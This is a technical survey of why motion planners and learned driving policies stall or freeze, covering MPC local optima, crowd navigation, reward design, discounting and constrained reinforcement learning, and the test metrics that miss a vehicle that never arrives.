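Random sampling can help, but only to a limited extent. MPPI draws its samples around the last plan, so few of them reach the other side of an obstacle when there is little noise. With more noise, some samples swerve left and others right, and if both groups get equal weight, their average leads straight into the obstacle. *Uncertainty Guided Exploratory Trajectory Optimization for Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that MPPI struggles when the last plan is far from the best one. Versions that maintain several groups of samples succeeded more often but typically took longer to converge. The paper's proposed method deliberately spreads out the candidate trajectories, and it reached the goal sooner on average than the methods it was compared with.

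Mixed-integer planning writes the choice of side into the problem as a variable $b$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 1 - Kb, \qquad y \le -1 + K(1-b),$$

where $K$ is a large number. If $b=0$, the first condition requires the vehicle to pass on the left and the second has no effect. If $b=1$, it is the other way round. The solver can then compare both sides, but the search can become very slow when there are many such variables. A newer method, graphs of convex sets, turns the search into a convex problem, but de Groot and colleagues judged in 2024 that it was not yet fast enough for real-time use and that it restricted the vehicle models and constraints.

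The planner T-MPC runs several ordinary solvers in parallel. In about 5 milliseconds, a random search through space and time finds up to four paths in different classes, and each path becomes the starting guess for one solver. A solver could still finish in a different class from the one it started in, so extra constraints keep its path on the same side of every obstacle as its starting guess. T-MPC reduces the objective value of the plan in the class the robot was already following by 25%, then chooses the valid plan with the lowest value. Without this reduction, the robot switched back and forth between classes and the planner more often found no valid plan. When the robot always kept to its previous class, journeys took longer.

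An extended version adds one solver without any of these constraints. If the planner picks the lowest-cost plan without a discount, its cost can never exceed that of the plan the ordinary MPC would have found in the same cycle. In simulations with 50 pedestrians, the average cost of the executed plans fell from 2.25 with the ordinary MPC to 1.05. But the average journey only shortened from 21.9 to 21.0 seconds, and the share of runs without a collision rose from 84% to 96%, which could be chance with 50 runs each. Another gap soon opens in a moving crowd, so a poor local optimum usually delays the robot by about a second, whereas at a fixed gate it can stop the robot from reaching its goal.

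A planner can also choose the side before it optimises. *Off the Beaten Track* (2023) describes a robot whose path planner picks the class. The MPC then optimises inside a corridor around that path, where the problem is convex. Lee and colleagues instead trained a second network to imitate the controller that tried all 16 combinations, and added the gaps between pairs of obstacles to the network's input. The planner then solved at most two problems per cycle, and the vehicle got past the gates in 52.2 seconds. In 100 runs with random traffic, it succeeded 90 times, compared with 97 for the full search and 80 to 83 for networks without the gap information. The planner took 18.6 milliseconds per cycle on one processor thread, while the full search took 35.5 milliseconds on sixteen.

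With a longer horizon, the solver has to plan around more obstacles and can get stuck in more places. *Temporal Cascading of Planning and Control for Quadrotor MPC* (2025) addresses this for drones by running parallel solvers only on the later part of the plan. These solvers search for a better route while the main controller keeps running at full speed.

### A learned starting plan on the motorway

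A learned policy can also supply the starting plan, as in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* by Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025, presented at a conference in 2023). Their basic MPC builds a convex approximation around the shifted previous plan in every cycle. SRMPC instead builds the approximation around a trajectory from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The policy's input includes the relative positions and speeds of up to six vehicles, the nearest one ahead and behind in each of three lanes. Its reward was highest at 25 m/s in the right-hand lane, and a separate learned penalty discouraged it from getting too close to other vehicles or approaching them too fast. In each cycle, SRMPC simulates the policy over the whole horizon and uses the resulting trajectory to linearise the vehicle model and the constraints. The cost function doesn't reward following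 that trajectory, so the MPC can improve on it. If the simulation fails, SRMPC uses the shifted plan instead.

Fischer and colleagues ran each controller for 1,000 simulated episodes per traffic density. Other vehicles started about 25 metres apart in light traffic and 15 metres apart in dense traffic.

| Traffic | Controller | Episodes ending in a collision or off the road | Average speed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
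| Light | Policy alone | 30.8% | 23.1 m/s |
| Light | MPC alone | 62.5% | 24.4 m/s |
| Light | SRMPC | 21.5% | 24.6 m/s |
| Dense | Policy alone | 54.0% | 22.5 m/s |
| Dense | MPC alone | 78.8% | 24.8 m/s |
| Dense | SRMPC | 35.3% | 24.5 m/s |

Changing the trajectory around which the MPC linearised its problem cut its failures by more than half. But these failures were crashes at close to the target speed, not stops. The collision constraints were soft, so the solver could return a plan that violated them when it found no better plan nearby. The study is good evidence that a solver's starting point matters, but only indirect evidence about vehicles that wait indefinitely.

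The traffic was also simple. Other vehicles never changed lanes, and they reacted to the controlled car only once it had entered their lane. SRMPC produced its starting plan by running the same simulator that generated the test traffic, which may have given it better forecasts than a real car would have. Fischer and colleagues didn't measure how much this step slowed the controller. They also didn't compare SRMPC with an MPC that tries one simple starting plan per lane, so it isn't clear that a learned policy was needed.

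### The freezing robot

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a failure they called the *freezing robot problem*, which no solver can fix. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) gives the full argument.

The obvious explanation is that predictions become less certain further into the future. Suppose a robot can estimate a pedestrian's velocity only to within 0.5 m/s in any direction. After one second the pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle one metre across. After five seconds the circle is five metres across, which is nearly the whole width of a six-metre corridor. A planner that avoids every possible position then has nowhere to go, although the pedestrian will occupy only a small part of that space. Some learned planners are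 similarly cautious. *CoopUQ* (2026), for example, penalizes a robot during training for being near any area where the forecast is too uncertain, even if nobody is likely to be there.

Most researchers therefore tried to predict each person more accurately. Trautman argues that this can't solve the problem in general. Let $r$ be the robot's path, $f_1,\dots,f_n$ the paths of $n$ people, and $z$ everything observed so far. The planner picks the $r$ with the lowest expected cost

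$$J(r) = \int c(r,f_1,\dots,f_n)\; p(f_1,\dots,f_n \mid z)\; df_1\cdots df_n ,$$

where $c$ charges for the length of the robot's path and for collisions. The crucial premise is that the predictions $p$ do not depend on $r$. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every navigation system before 2010 worked this way, predicting first and acting afterwards.

If the predictions are perfect, the integral reduces to $c(r,\bar f_1,\dots,\bar f_n)$, where the bars mark the paths that people will actually take, and the robot has to fit its path into the space they leave. Each extra person in a fixed area reduces that space until, above some density, no acceptable path remains. Uncertainty in the predictions makes the problem worse. Trautman accepts that better predictions help in sparser crowds, so the argument establishes that there is a limit but not the density at which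 a particular robot will reach it.

A robot can find its way blocked even in a room that isn't packed. If two people are walking towards it side by side with 60 centimetres between them, and it needs a metre, the gap is too narrow even when the robot predicts their paths perfectly. It goes round them or stops, although most people would have stepped apart to let it through. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot drove into a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

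### Predicting that people will make room

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the robot and the people together. Their model, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate distribution over paths for each person and for the robot, and multiplies them by an interaction term $\psi$:

$$p(r,f_1,\dots,f_n\mid z)\;\propto\;\psi(r,f_1,\dots,f_n)\;p(r\mid z)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(f_i\mid z).$$

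The term $\psi$ is near zero whenever two paths come too close at the same moment. The planner searches for the most probable combination of paths, and the robot follows its own path from that combination. In the example above, each person might move 20 centimetres aside in that combination.

How much the robot relies on others to make room depends on the spread of the separate distributions. Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on and need to be one metre apart sideways to pass. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same spread, the most probable outcome is that each moves half a metre. If the person's distribution is half as wide, the most probable outcome is that the robot moves 80 centimetres and the person moves 20.

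Trautman tested the approach in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities approaching one person per square metre, a version that also modelled people's possible destinations did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. One based on the dynamic window approach was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, so a robot relying on its own sensors would probably have done worse.

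These results support modelling cooperation, but they come from people moving at walking pace who had good reason to avoid a robot. Trautman warns against the simpler assumption that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot chooses, because it would make the robot dangerously aggressive. In the joint model, new observations can override the expectation of cooperation. If someone keeps walking straight ahead, the model gradually comes to predict that they will continue, and the robot moves aside. This works only if there is enough time to observe and react, and a car and a cyclist 20 metres apart and closing at 20 m/s have one second.

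Driving in dense traffic needs the same kind of prediction. Suppose a car needs a nine-metre gap to merge into a queue moving at 5 m/s with eight-metre gaps. If the planner predicts constant speeds, no gap ever becomes large enough, and the car waits until the queue ends. If the driver behind a gap goes half a metre per second slower for two seconds, the gap grows to nine metres and the car can merge. Only a planner that predicts how drivers respond to the car can plan for this.

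*PRECOG* (2019), an early example from driving, learns a joint forecast of several vehicles from recorded traffic and searches that forecast for a plan that takes the car towards its goal. Its objective also scores how plausible every vehicle's behaviour is, because scoring only the car's own trajectory might lead to plans that put human drivers in unusual and precarious situations.

Cooperative robots can also fail to coordinate. For example, two robots meeting in a doorway may each have a good plan in which the other goes first. *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024) treats this as a problem of getting the robots to choose the same equilibrium, and has each robot favour actions that the others would predict. This creates an informal convention, but only if the robots' predictions are similar enough.

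Derajić studies more cautious planners, which don't rely on others to help avoid a collision. A car's planner can combine the two approaches by using cooperative predictions to decide how to make progress, while keeping in reserve a fail-safe trajectory that doesn't depend on anyone's help. The merging car could then edge towards the gap and signal its intention, but would commit only once the gap had opened.

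### Gridlock among robots

In a dense group of robots, a controller can easily fail even if it avoids every collision. *SRL-MPC* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10 to 25 robots of random shapes crossing a ten-metre square to random goals, where they parked and became obstacles for the rest. An episode succeeded only if every robot arrived within 50 seconds without a collision. The table compares SRL-MPC with AVOCADO, an existing method that reacts to nearby robots and estimates how cooperative each one is. Each entry is a percentage of 100 episodes.

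| Robots | AVOCADO: collision | AVOCADO: timeout | SRL-MPC: collision | SRL-MPC: timeout |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 63 | 6 | 1 |
| 25 | 0 | 89 | 6 | 2 |

AVOCADO would rank first if only collisions were measured. Its timeout figures may make it look worse than it is, since one stuck robot is enough to fail an episode. If robots got stuck independently, a failure rate of one in 12 per robot would cause 89% of episodes with 25 robots to time out. Still, AVOCADO already estimates cooperation, so allowing for cooperation doesn't prevent gridlock on its own.

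SRL-MPC plans only half a second ahead. A learned policy observes the distances and directions to the five nearest neighbours and continually adjusts three MPC settings: how closely to follow the reference path, how strongly to keep to the reference commands, and how far to stay from others. The MPC still computes every command, and it penalises plans that approach a neighbour too quickly.

With fixed, hand-set weights instead of the policy, 20 robots had collisions in 5% of episodes and timed out in 20%. When Han and colleagues let the solver refine each plan four times per cycle instead of once, the collisions disappeared but timeouts rose to 71%. With four refinements and the policy adjusting the weights, there were no collisions or timeouts in 100 episodes. Changing the weights therefore let the robots finish without a longer horizon. The hand-set weights on path following and commands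 were at the extremes of the range available to the policy, so a better fixed choice might have closed some of the gap.

The policy had trained only among robots running the same policy, which all made room for one another. When five robots met five moving obstacles that never gave way, SRL-MPC had collisions in 15% of episodes, compared with 1% for AVOCADO. The SRL-MPC policy may have learned to rely on others yielding, although nothing in its objective specifies this. Learning does not always prevent timeouts either. SARL, a learned policy that controls the robot directly, timed out in 52% of episodes with the same obstacles.

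### Finding out why a vehicle is stuck

An engineer with a recording of a stuck vehicle can restart a simulation from that moment and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Likely cause if the vehicle then arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the horizon | The benefit of the detour came after the plan ended | The wall on the grid |
| Start the solver from a plan on the other side of the obstacle | The solver was stuck in a local optimum | The post on the bend |
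| Change the weights | The cost function made stopping too cheap | The dense groups in Han and colleagues' tests |
| Replace the predictions with what the others really did | The predictions were wrong or too cautious | The pedestrian who seemed to fill the corridor |

More than one change may work. For example, the car behind the parked truck gets past with either a longer horizon or a lower penalty for leaving its path. If a new starting guess gets the vehicle moving, the engineer should check that the new plan has a lower objective value than stopping, because otherwise the solver did not cause the stop.

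A change that doesn't get the vehicle moving is weaker evidence about the cause than one that does. Lengthening the horizon also adds local optima and gives the predictions more time to spread, so the vehicle may stay put even if the old horizon was too short. Changing the weights won't move a car whose reference speed is zero.

The test with the true future is the easiest to misread, because the people in the recording were walking around a robot that stood still. If two of them passed it side by side, the recording contains no gap, and the robot stays frozen even with perfect knowledge of their paths. *Frozone* (2020) credits the earliest work on freezing with the same point, that perfect predictions of pedestrians' paths don't help unless the planner also models cooperation. To test for cooperation, the engineer needs simulated people who respond when the robot starts to move, and some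 of them should refuse to give way.

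## How learned policies account for distant goals, and where they fail

If a car's learned policy was trained on enough blocked streets, the network's weights already reflect the benefit of taking the side street around the lorry. The car can then choose that route by evaluating the network, without searching for it while it waits. Whether training achieves this depends on the reward, the discount factor and how training episodes end.

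### How a late reward reaches an early action

Suppose a vehicle passes four decision points, A, B, C and D, and then arrives. The only reward is 1, for arriving. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5, and every value estimate starts at zero. After each move, the temporal-difference correction shifts the estimate for the point the vehicle has just left. The estimate goes halfway towards the sum of the reward and $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next point.

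| After run | A | B | C | D |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Many | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first run, only the estimate for D changes, because only the move from D earns a reward. In the second run, the estimate for C rises to $0.5\times0.9\times0.5=0.225$ because D now has a value. The effect of reaching the goal moves back one decision per run and reaches A in the fourth. On the grid with the wall, where the detour takes 24 steps, the estimate for the starting cell would still be zero after 23 successful runs along the same route.

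Once the value estimates have stopped changing, the vehicle at A can choose its action with one comparison. Moving on is worth $0.9\times0.81=0.729$, and waiting for a step is worth $0.9\times0.729=0.656$, so it moves. This comparison requires a model that predicts the next state. Reiter and colleagues describe methods that don't need this model because they learn a separate value for each action in each state.

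Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions directly. After action $u$ in state $x$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u\mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and the *advantage* $\hat A$ measures how much better the result was than the average for that state. Suppose a policy turns into the side street in 10% of runs, that turning earns a discounted return of 0.7, and that staying earns nothing. The average is 0.07, so a turn has an advantage of 0.63. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of turning and $\eta=1$, one run with a turn raises its probability from 10% to 16%.

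Most systems estimate the advantage by adding up the temporal-difference errors that follow the action, weighting an error $k$ steps later by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. With the common choice $\lambda=0.95$, an error 100 steps later has a weight of at most 0.6%. The learned value function therefore has to account for more distant events, which it does gradually, as the table shows.

### The horizon in the discount factor

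Training with a discount factor $\gamma$ gives learned policies a horizon too. Discounting multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, and engineers often call $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps the *effective horizon*. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten decisions per second, the effective horizon is 100 steps, or 10 seconds. Discounting multiplies a reward 60 seconds (600 steps) away by about 0.0024.

Three recent driving systems differ greatly in design. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy in GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which all the traffic learns together. Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026), in *MILER*, trained an off-road driving policy in simulation and ran it on two real vehicles. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a one-tenth-scale car to race on a real track.

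| Training | Discount per step | Step length | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 60 s away |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Example above | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 10 s | 0.0024 |
| Honda and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.05 s | 5 s | 0.000006 |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 0.999 | 0.3 s | 300 s | 0.82 |
| Steinecker and colleagues | 1 | any | unlimited | 1 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, unlike those beyond the end of an MPC plan. If arrival is the only reward, even a weight of 0.0024 makes arriving better than not arriving. But other reward terms can outweigh it. If arrival in 60 seconds gives a reward of 100 and setting off carries a discomfort penalty of 1, the discounted arrival reward is only 0.24 and the best policy is to stay. Small values are also hard to learn. Setting off now instead of one step later changes that 0.24 by about 1%, and a network's estimation error can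 easily exceed that.

Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ also has disadvantages. Reiter and colleagues note that repeated Bellman updates converge from any starting estimate if $\gamma$ is below 1, but this is not guaranteed in general when $\gamma$ equals 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average reward adds the same large amount to every value, which Honda and colleagues found can destabilise learning.

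Discounting can also lead a policy to break traffic rules to reach its goals sooner. Suppose a car in GIGAFLOW is at a red light, with goals ahead worth 4 in total and a penalty of 1 for running the light. Waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of those goals by about 0.13, so the car should wait. Waiting two minutes would reduce it by 1.3, so the car would earn more reward by running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by keeping every red light in training to 10 seconds or less, and found that the policy still waited at much longer red lights in tests. Steinecker and colleagues removed the discount, partly to prevent hasty driving.

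### Rewards that recreate the trap

When a policy is rewarded only on arrival (a *sparse* reward), temporal-difference learning has no reward to propagate to earlier states until some run reaches the goal. Like a planner that samples at random, a policy that began training on the grid with random actions would almost never get round the wall in 24 steps. Longer runs would help, but most early training would still provide no useful signal.

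The usual remedy is to reward progress, but this can recreate the trap of a straight-line distance cost. Suppose the vehicle earns 1 for every cell it moves closer to the goal and loses 1 for every cell it moves away, with distance measured as if the wall were absent. The detour first loses 7 and then earns 17, while waiting earns nothing, so the detour is better without discounting. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.924, an effective horizon of 13 steps, the early losses outweigh the discounted gains and waiting is optimal. At $\gamma=0.99$ the detour has a discounted return of 7.8, but until some run gets past the corner, the training data contain only losses from moving up.

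In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of progress reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It adds $\gamma\Phi(x^+)-\Phi(x)$ at each step, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. If $\Phi$ is minus the straight-line distance, the added rewards total 10 for both the detour and waiting forever, so the reward for arrival determines which is better. The detour's early moves can still look discouraging during training. Measuring progress along a route around the wall avoids this, because every step of the detour then counts as progress.

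Rewards for good driving can also encourage stopping. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) studied a widely used reward that adds up terms for speed, position and orientation. It gives the car a reward at every step for having zero speed at a red light. In the CARLA driving simulator, where red lights are long and green lights are short, some policies learned to wait through the green light and collect the reward for the next red one. Most later abandoned this behaviour, but the final policies still slowed down when approaching green lights.

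The same reward caused a worse failure when each training update averaged over 1,024 samples instead of 256. On many routes the policy did not drive, because standing still earned good position and orientation rewards. Its driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, fell from 34 to 2.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with

$$r_t = \Delta_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T,$$

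where $\Delta_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. The factors $p_{i,t}$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for offences such as speeding. A collision ends the run and costs $T=1$, which is small enough not to discourage an untrained policy from driving. A route has only 100 percentage points to collect, so standing still cannot earn an endless stream of reward. With this reward, the larger batches raised the driving score from 21 to 38.

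Increasing training from 10 million to 300 million samples, with larger batches, raised the score further, from 31 to 64, and average route completion from 63% to 82%. A rule-based planner scored 73 and completed every route, but it had information about the test scenarios that a real car would not have.

### A limit on average cost

Choosing the right penalty for a collision is difficult for the same reason that weights are difficult to choose in MPC. A *constrained Markov decision process* avoids the choice by keeping reward $r$ and safety cost $c$ separate:

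$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)\Big]\le d .$$

$J_r$ is the expected total reward and $d$ is the permitted expected cost. *Lagrangian* training turns the limit back into a penalty but adjusts its size automatically. It improves the policy on $J_r-\lambda J_c$ and, at intervals, updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big).$$

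The penalty rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

This limits an average, whereas a hard constraint in MPC applies to every plan. Suppose each journey earns a reward of 1 and has a 1% chance of a collision, which counts as 1 towards the limit, and that the vehicle cannot drive any more safely. If the limit is 0.005, ignoring discounting, the best permitted policy sets off in half of the runs and stays parked in the rest. It meets the limit even though each journey it makes still has a 1% chance of a collision.

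Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit is wrong wherever a violation would be catastrophic. They require the probability of any violation during a run to be zero. Because costs cannot be negative, this is equivalent to $d=0$. In Lagrangian training, $J_c-d$ can then never be negative, so the multiplier can never fall. In the example, once $\lambda$ passes 100, staying parked scores better than driving. Wagner and colleagues report that, in practice, small penalties tend to produce unsafe policies, while large ones tend to produce policies that rarely complete the task.

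The paper also shows how a different method, constrained policy optimisation, can fail at the task. When a policy is over the cost limit, this method ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. For example, a policy might turn into a side street in 10% of runs and sometimes hit a kerb there. It could reduce the cost by learning to steer better in the side street or by turning in less often. In the paper's two-decision version of this problem, the probability of entering never rises above its starting value, even though a policy could always enter without incurring a cost.

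Wagner and colleagues' method requires each update to achieve only a set fraction of the largest available cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward. They prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version reaches the highest reward possible at zero cost if a zero-cost policy exists. The practical version approximates those updates and has weaker guarantees. Unlike a safety filter, neither version checks individual actions on the road.

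### Meeting the limit without doing the task

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023), test these methods on simulated robots that reach targets, push objects or press buttons among hazards. Safety-Gymnasium compares each policy's reward with that of an unconstrained policy, and its cost, a measure of safety violations, with a limit, commonly 25 per episode. If a task adds 1 to the cost for each step of contact with an obstacle, a robot can average 24 such steps per episode and still count as safe.

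A tighter cost limit can prevent a policy from doing much of its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a limit of 20 to every task, and returns on the pushing and button tasks fell to near zero for all four methods. On the pushing task, the Lagrangian policy met the limit with a cost of 19.8 but earned a return of only 1.8. The paper concludes that limits should vary with a task's difficulty. Wagner and colleagues object to this because a limit chosen to make the task learnable no longer reflects how much harm is acceptable.

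*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports an even clearer failure. An unconstrained policy had an average cost of 299. A method that inferred the constraints from demonstrations reduced this by 88%, to 35, but its return was −14. These benchmarks reward progress towards the target, so a robot that never moved would score about zero. The paper's own method reduced the cost less, by 76%, to 70.

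*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, evaluated seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, training each policy for 500 million steps. No method was best across the tasks, and learning safely from camera images remained largely unsolved. The robots are small and simulated, so their scores are weak evidence about cars. The results do show that an assessor needs to measure both task performance and safety violations, because a robot that does not attempt the task may also have few violations.

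### Copying a driver who is standing still

Imitation learning avoids designing a reward, but the policies it produces can still get stuck. Codevilla, Santana, López and Gaidon reported in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) that policies they had trained to copy recorded driving sometimes stopped and did not restart, even when the road was clear. They called this the *inertia problem*.

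The cause is in the training data. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and a recorder saves ten frames per second, the recording has about 300 frames of a stationary car, and the driver stays stopped in all but the last. A network that learns "if the speed is zero, stay put" matches the driver in 99.7% of these frames without using the light's color, so its training error can be very low. On the road, that rule keeps the car stopped after any halt, including one the policy made by mistake.

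Codevilla and colleagues made the network also predict the car's speed from the camera image, so that it had to learn in which scenes the car should move. This reduced but did not eliminate the problem. Some later systems hid the car's past motion from the network during part of training, or added a rule that makes the car creep forward after a long stop.

Letting the policy drive during training addresses the cause more directly. In the DAgger method, the learner drives and an expert labels the situations that result, so a mistaken stop produces training examples in which the right action is to go. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines DAgger with self-play as an alternative to copying recordings, because reinforcement learning directly from images needed too much computation at that scale.

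### Learning from 1.6 billion kilometres of traffic

*Self-play* trains a policy among copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum, because the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. GIGAFLOW trained a driving policy this way in 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-GPU computer. Training used no recordings of human drivers. Each road user had its own randomly chosen reward weights, so the traffic included both cautious and reckless drivers.

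Without further training, the policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks. It completed 97% to 99% of the route distance on three sets of CARLA routes. In a separate test in GIGAFLOW, cautious versions of the policy drove all 50 cars in each simulated world and averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That figure can't be compared with human crash rates, because every car followed the same policy.

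In a test that closely resembles the blocked street, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead on the car's usual route. The policy took another way to its goal without any search while driving, but its inputs helped. It receives points along the lanes up to 200 metres away, each labelled with its distance to the next goal along the road network. A shortest-path algorithm computes these distances before training. The obstruction was within that range, so the policy had to learn only when to leave the shortest route. The test is good evidence that training can prepare a policy for a detour, but it does not show that the policy could find one without a map.

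The result may depend heavily on scale. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The better of their two policies completed 67% to 84% of the distance on the same three sets of CARLA routes. It had about a tenth as many parameters as the GIGAFLOW policy and trained on 57 years of driving. The GIGAFLOW policy had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

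Their policies became blocked in 17% of scenarios. In some, the car pulled out to pass another vehicle and met an oncoming one. Both drivers braked in time, but then neither gave way. In others, the car stopped halfway through a tight turn although it had room to finish, perhaps because the Tartu map had no such turns. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies rely too much on cooperation from others. In self-play, the oncoming driver would have had the same training, unlike CARLA's scripted driver.

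Self-play teaches a policy only the rules that affect its reward. In 63 test encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. The policy also sometimes avoided the penalty for crossing a red light's stop line by driving round the line in the oncoming lane.

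Several projects try to bring self-play closer to human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human driving as a source of reward, because a policy that only maximises its own reward may not coordinate safely with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of human driving to training on 100 maps reduced the collision rate from 34.6% to 22.4% in simple simulated traffic. Adding three hours reduced it less, to 25.5%. Using more maps had a larger effect, and the rate was 7.6% with 50,000 maps and no human data.

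High completion rates do not always involve distant goals. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) achieved over 99% goal completion in scenarios from Waymo's data. Those recordings last about nine seconds, so a policy could do very well on them with an effective horizon too short for a 400-metre detour.

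### How the end of a run changes what a policy learns

The value that training assigns to the final state of a practice run affects every earlier decision. In the example with four decision points, suppose the estimates have settled and a run reaches its time limit just after the vehicle moves from C to D. If training treats the time limit as the end of all reward, the estimate for C falls from 0.9 to 0.45, although the road has not changed. GIGAFLOW's runs lasted at most six minutes. When a run reached the limit, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added the value function's estimate of the reward that would have followed, so the policy learned as if the journey continued.

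Collisions raise a similar question when the vehicle can recover from them. In Honda and colleagues' experiments, a simple controller backed the small car away from the wall and the car drove on, usually within about two seconds. Most methods treat the collision as the end of the run and give the future a value of zero. Honda and colleagues call this a *hidden collision penalty*, since it comes on top of the penalty in the reward. ReBound instead uses the target

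$$r + \gamma^{L}\max_{u'}Q(x',u'),$$

where $L$ is the number of steps until the learned policy resumes control, $x'$ is the state after recovery, and $Q$ is the value of an action. With an average recovery of 38 steps, a collision removes about a third of the future value. The team also subtracted a running average from the rewards, without which learning was unstable.

The table compares results on a simulated copy of the laboratory track. All three learned versions used the same base algorithm, and each test run ended at the first collision.

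| Controller | Future value kept after a collision in training | Average return | Runs with a collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collision ends the run | 0% | 52.9 | 70% |
| Recovery counts as instantaneous | 99% | 11.1 | 100% |
| ReBound | 68% | 139.7 | 3% |
| MPPI, no learning | none learned | 7.6 | 0% |

Ending the run after a collision imposed the largest penalty but did not produce the safest learned policy. The true value dropped so sharply near the wall that the network could not represent it, and the policy misjudged corners. ReBound's smaller drop was easier to learn. MPPI, which planned one second ahead, had no collisions because it stopped in front of walls.

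On the real track, ReBound averaged 2.0 m/s, compared with 1.4 m/s for the version that treated collisions as final and 0.4 m/s for MPPI. Each learned version had only one real-world training run, so chance could account for some of the difference. With another base algorithm, ReBound improved the return on two simulated tracks and lowered it on a third. ReBound treats every collision as recoverable, which is reasonable for a toy-sized car among soft barriers but not for a car on the road.

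Without discounting or a time penalty, a policy receives the same total reward whether the vehicle sets off now or later, so it could delay leaving forever. In MILER, Steinecker and colleagues therefore ended a run as soon as the vehicle stopped, and rewarded stopping only near the goal. This works on a track without traffic, but a car in a city must be able to wait at a red light.

They also began training with reduced penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and rough driving, and raised them to full strength over the first 2% of training. With full penalties from the start, the policy might have settled on standing still before it learned to drive. Training used a billion samples from more than two million runs on artificial maps and took 68 hours on one GPU. As in Jaeger and colleagues' work, the main reward was progress along a route.

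The policy received route points up to 80 metres ahead, but its obstacle map extended at most 30 metres in any direction. At 35 km/h, the vehicle needed 28.4 metres to stop. In training, its speed stayed limited even when the target speed was above 40 km/h, which Steinecker and colleagues attribute to the map's short range. Removing the discount had given the policy an unlimited reward horizon, but the range of the map still limited how fast it could safely drive.

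The two real vehicles, weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, drove a combined 17.3 kilometres on a three-kilometre test track without human intervention, reaching 33.6 km/h. The track included hairpin bends, tall grass and gaps between obstacles. Each vehicle attempted three laps. On the second vehicle's last lap, in rain and failing light, the perception system marked too much of a narrow gap as blocked. The vehicle had driven through the gap on the previous lap, but this time it stopped in front of it and did not finish.

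## How tests and public roads record a vehicle that is safe but does not arrive

Steinecker and colleagues' vehicle stopped in front of the narrow gap on its last lap without hitting anything. That lap would get a perfect score in a test that counts only collisions. Whether a stop like this appears in published results depends on what the testers measure.

### What the usual measures count

The *success rate* is the share of runs in which the vehicle arrives within the time limit without a collision or other disqualifying event. The *collision rate* is the share of runs with at least one collision, though some tests count collisions per kilometre instead. The *timeout rate* is the share of runs that end because the time limit is reached, and *route completion* is the percentage of the planned distance that the vehicle covers.

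A car that stays parked through 100 runs has a collision rate of zero, the lowest possible, but its timeout rate is 100% and its success rate and route completion are zero. Counting collisions per kilometre barely helps, because a car that drives ten metres safely and then stops for good also has a rate of zero.

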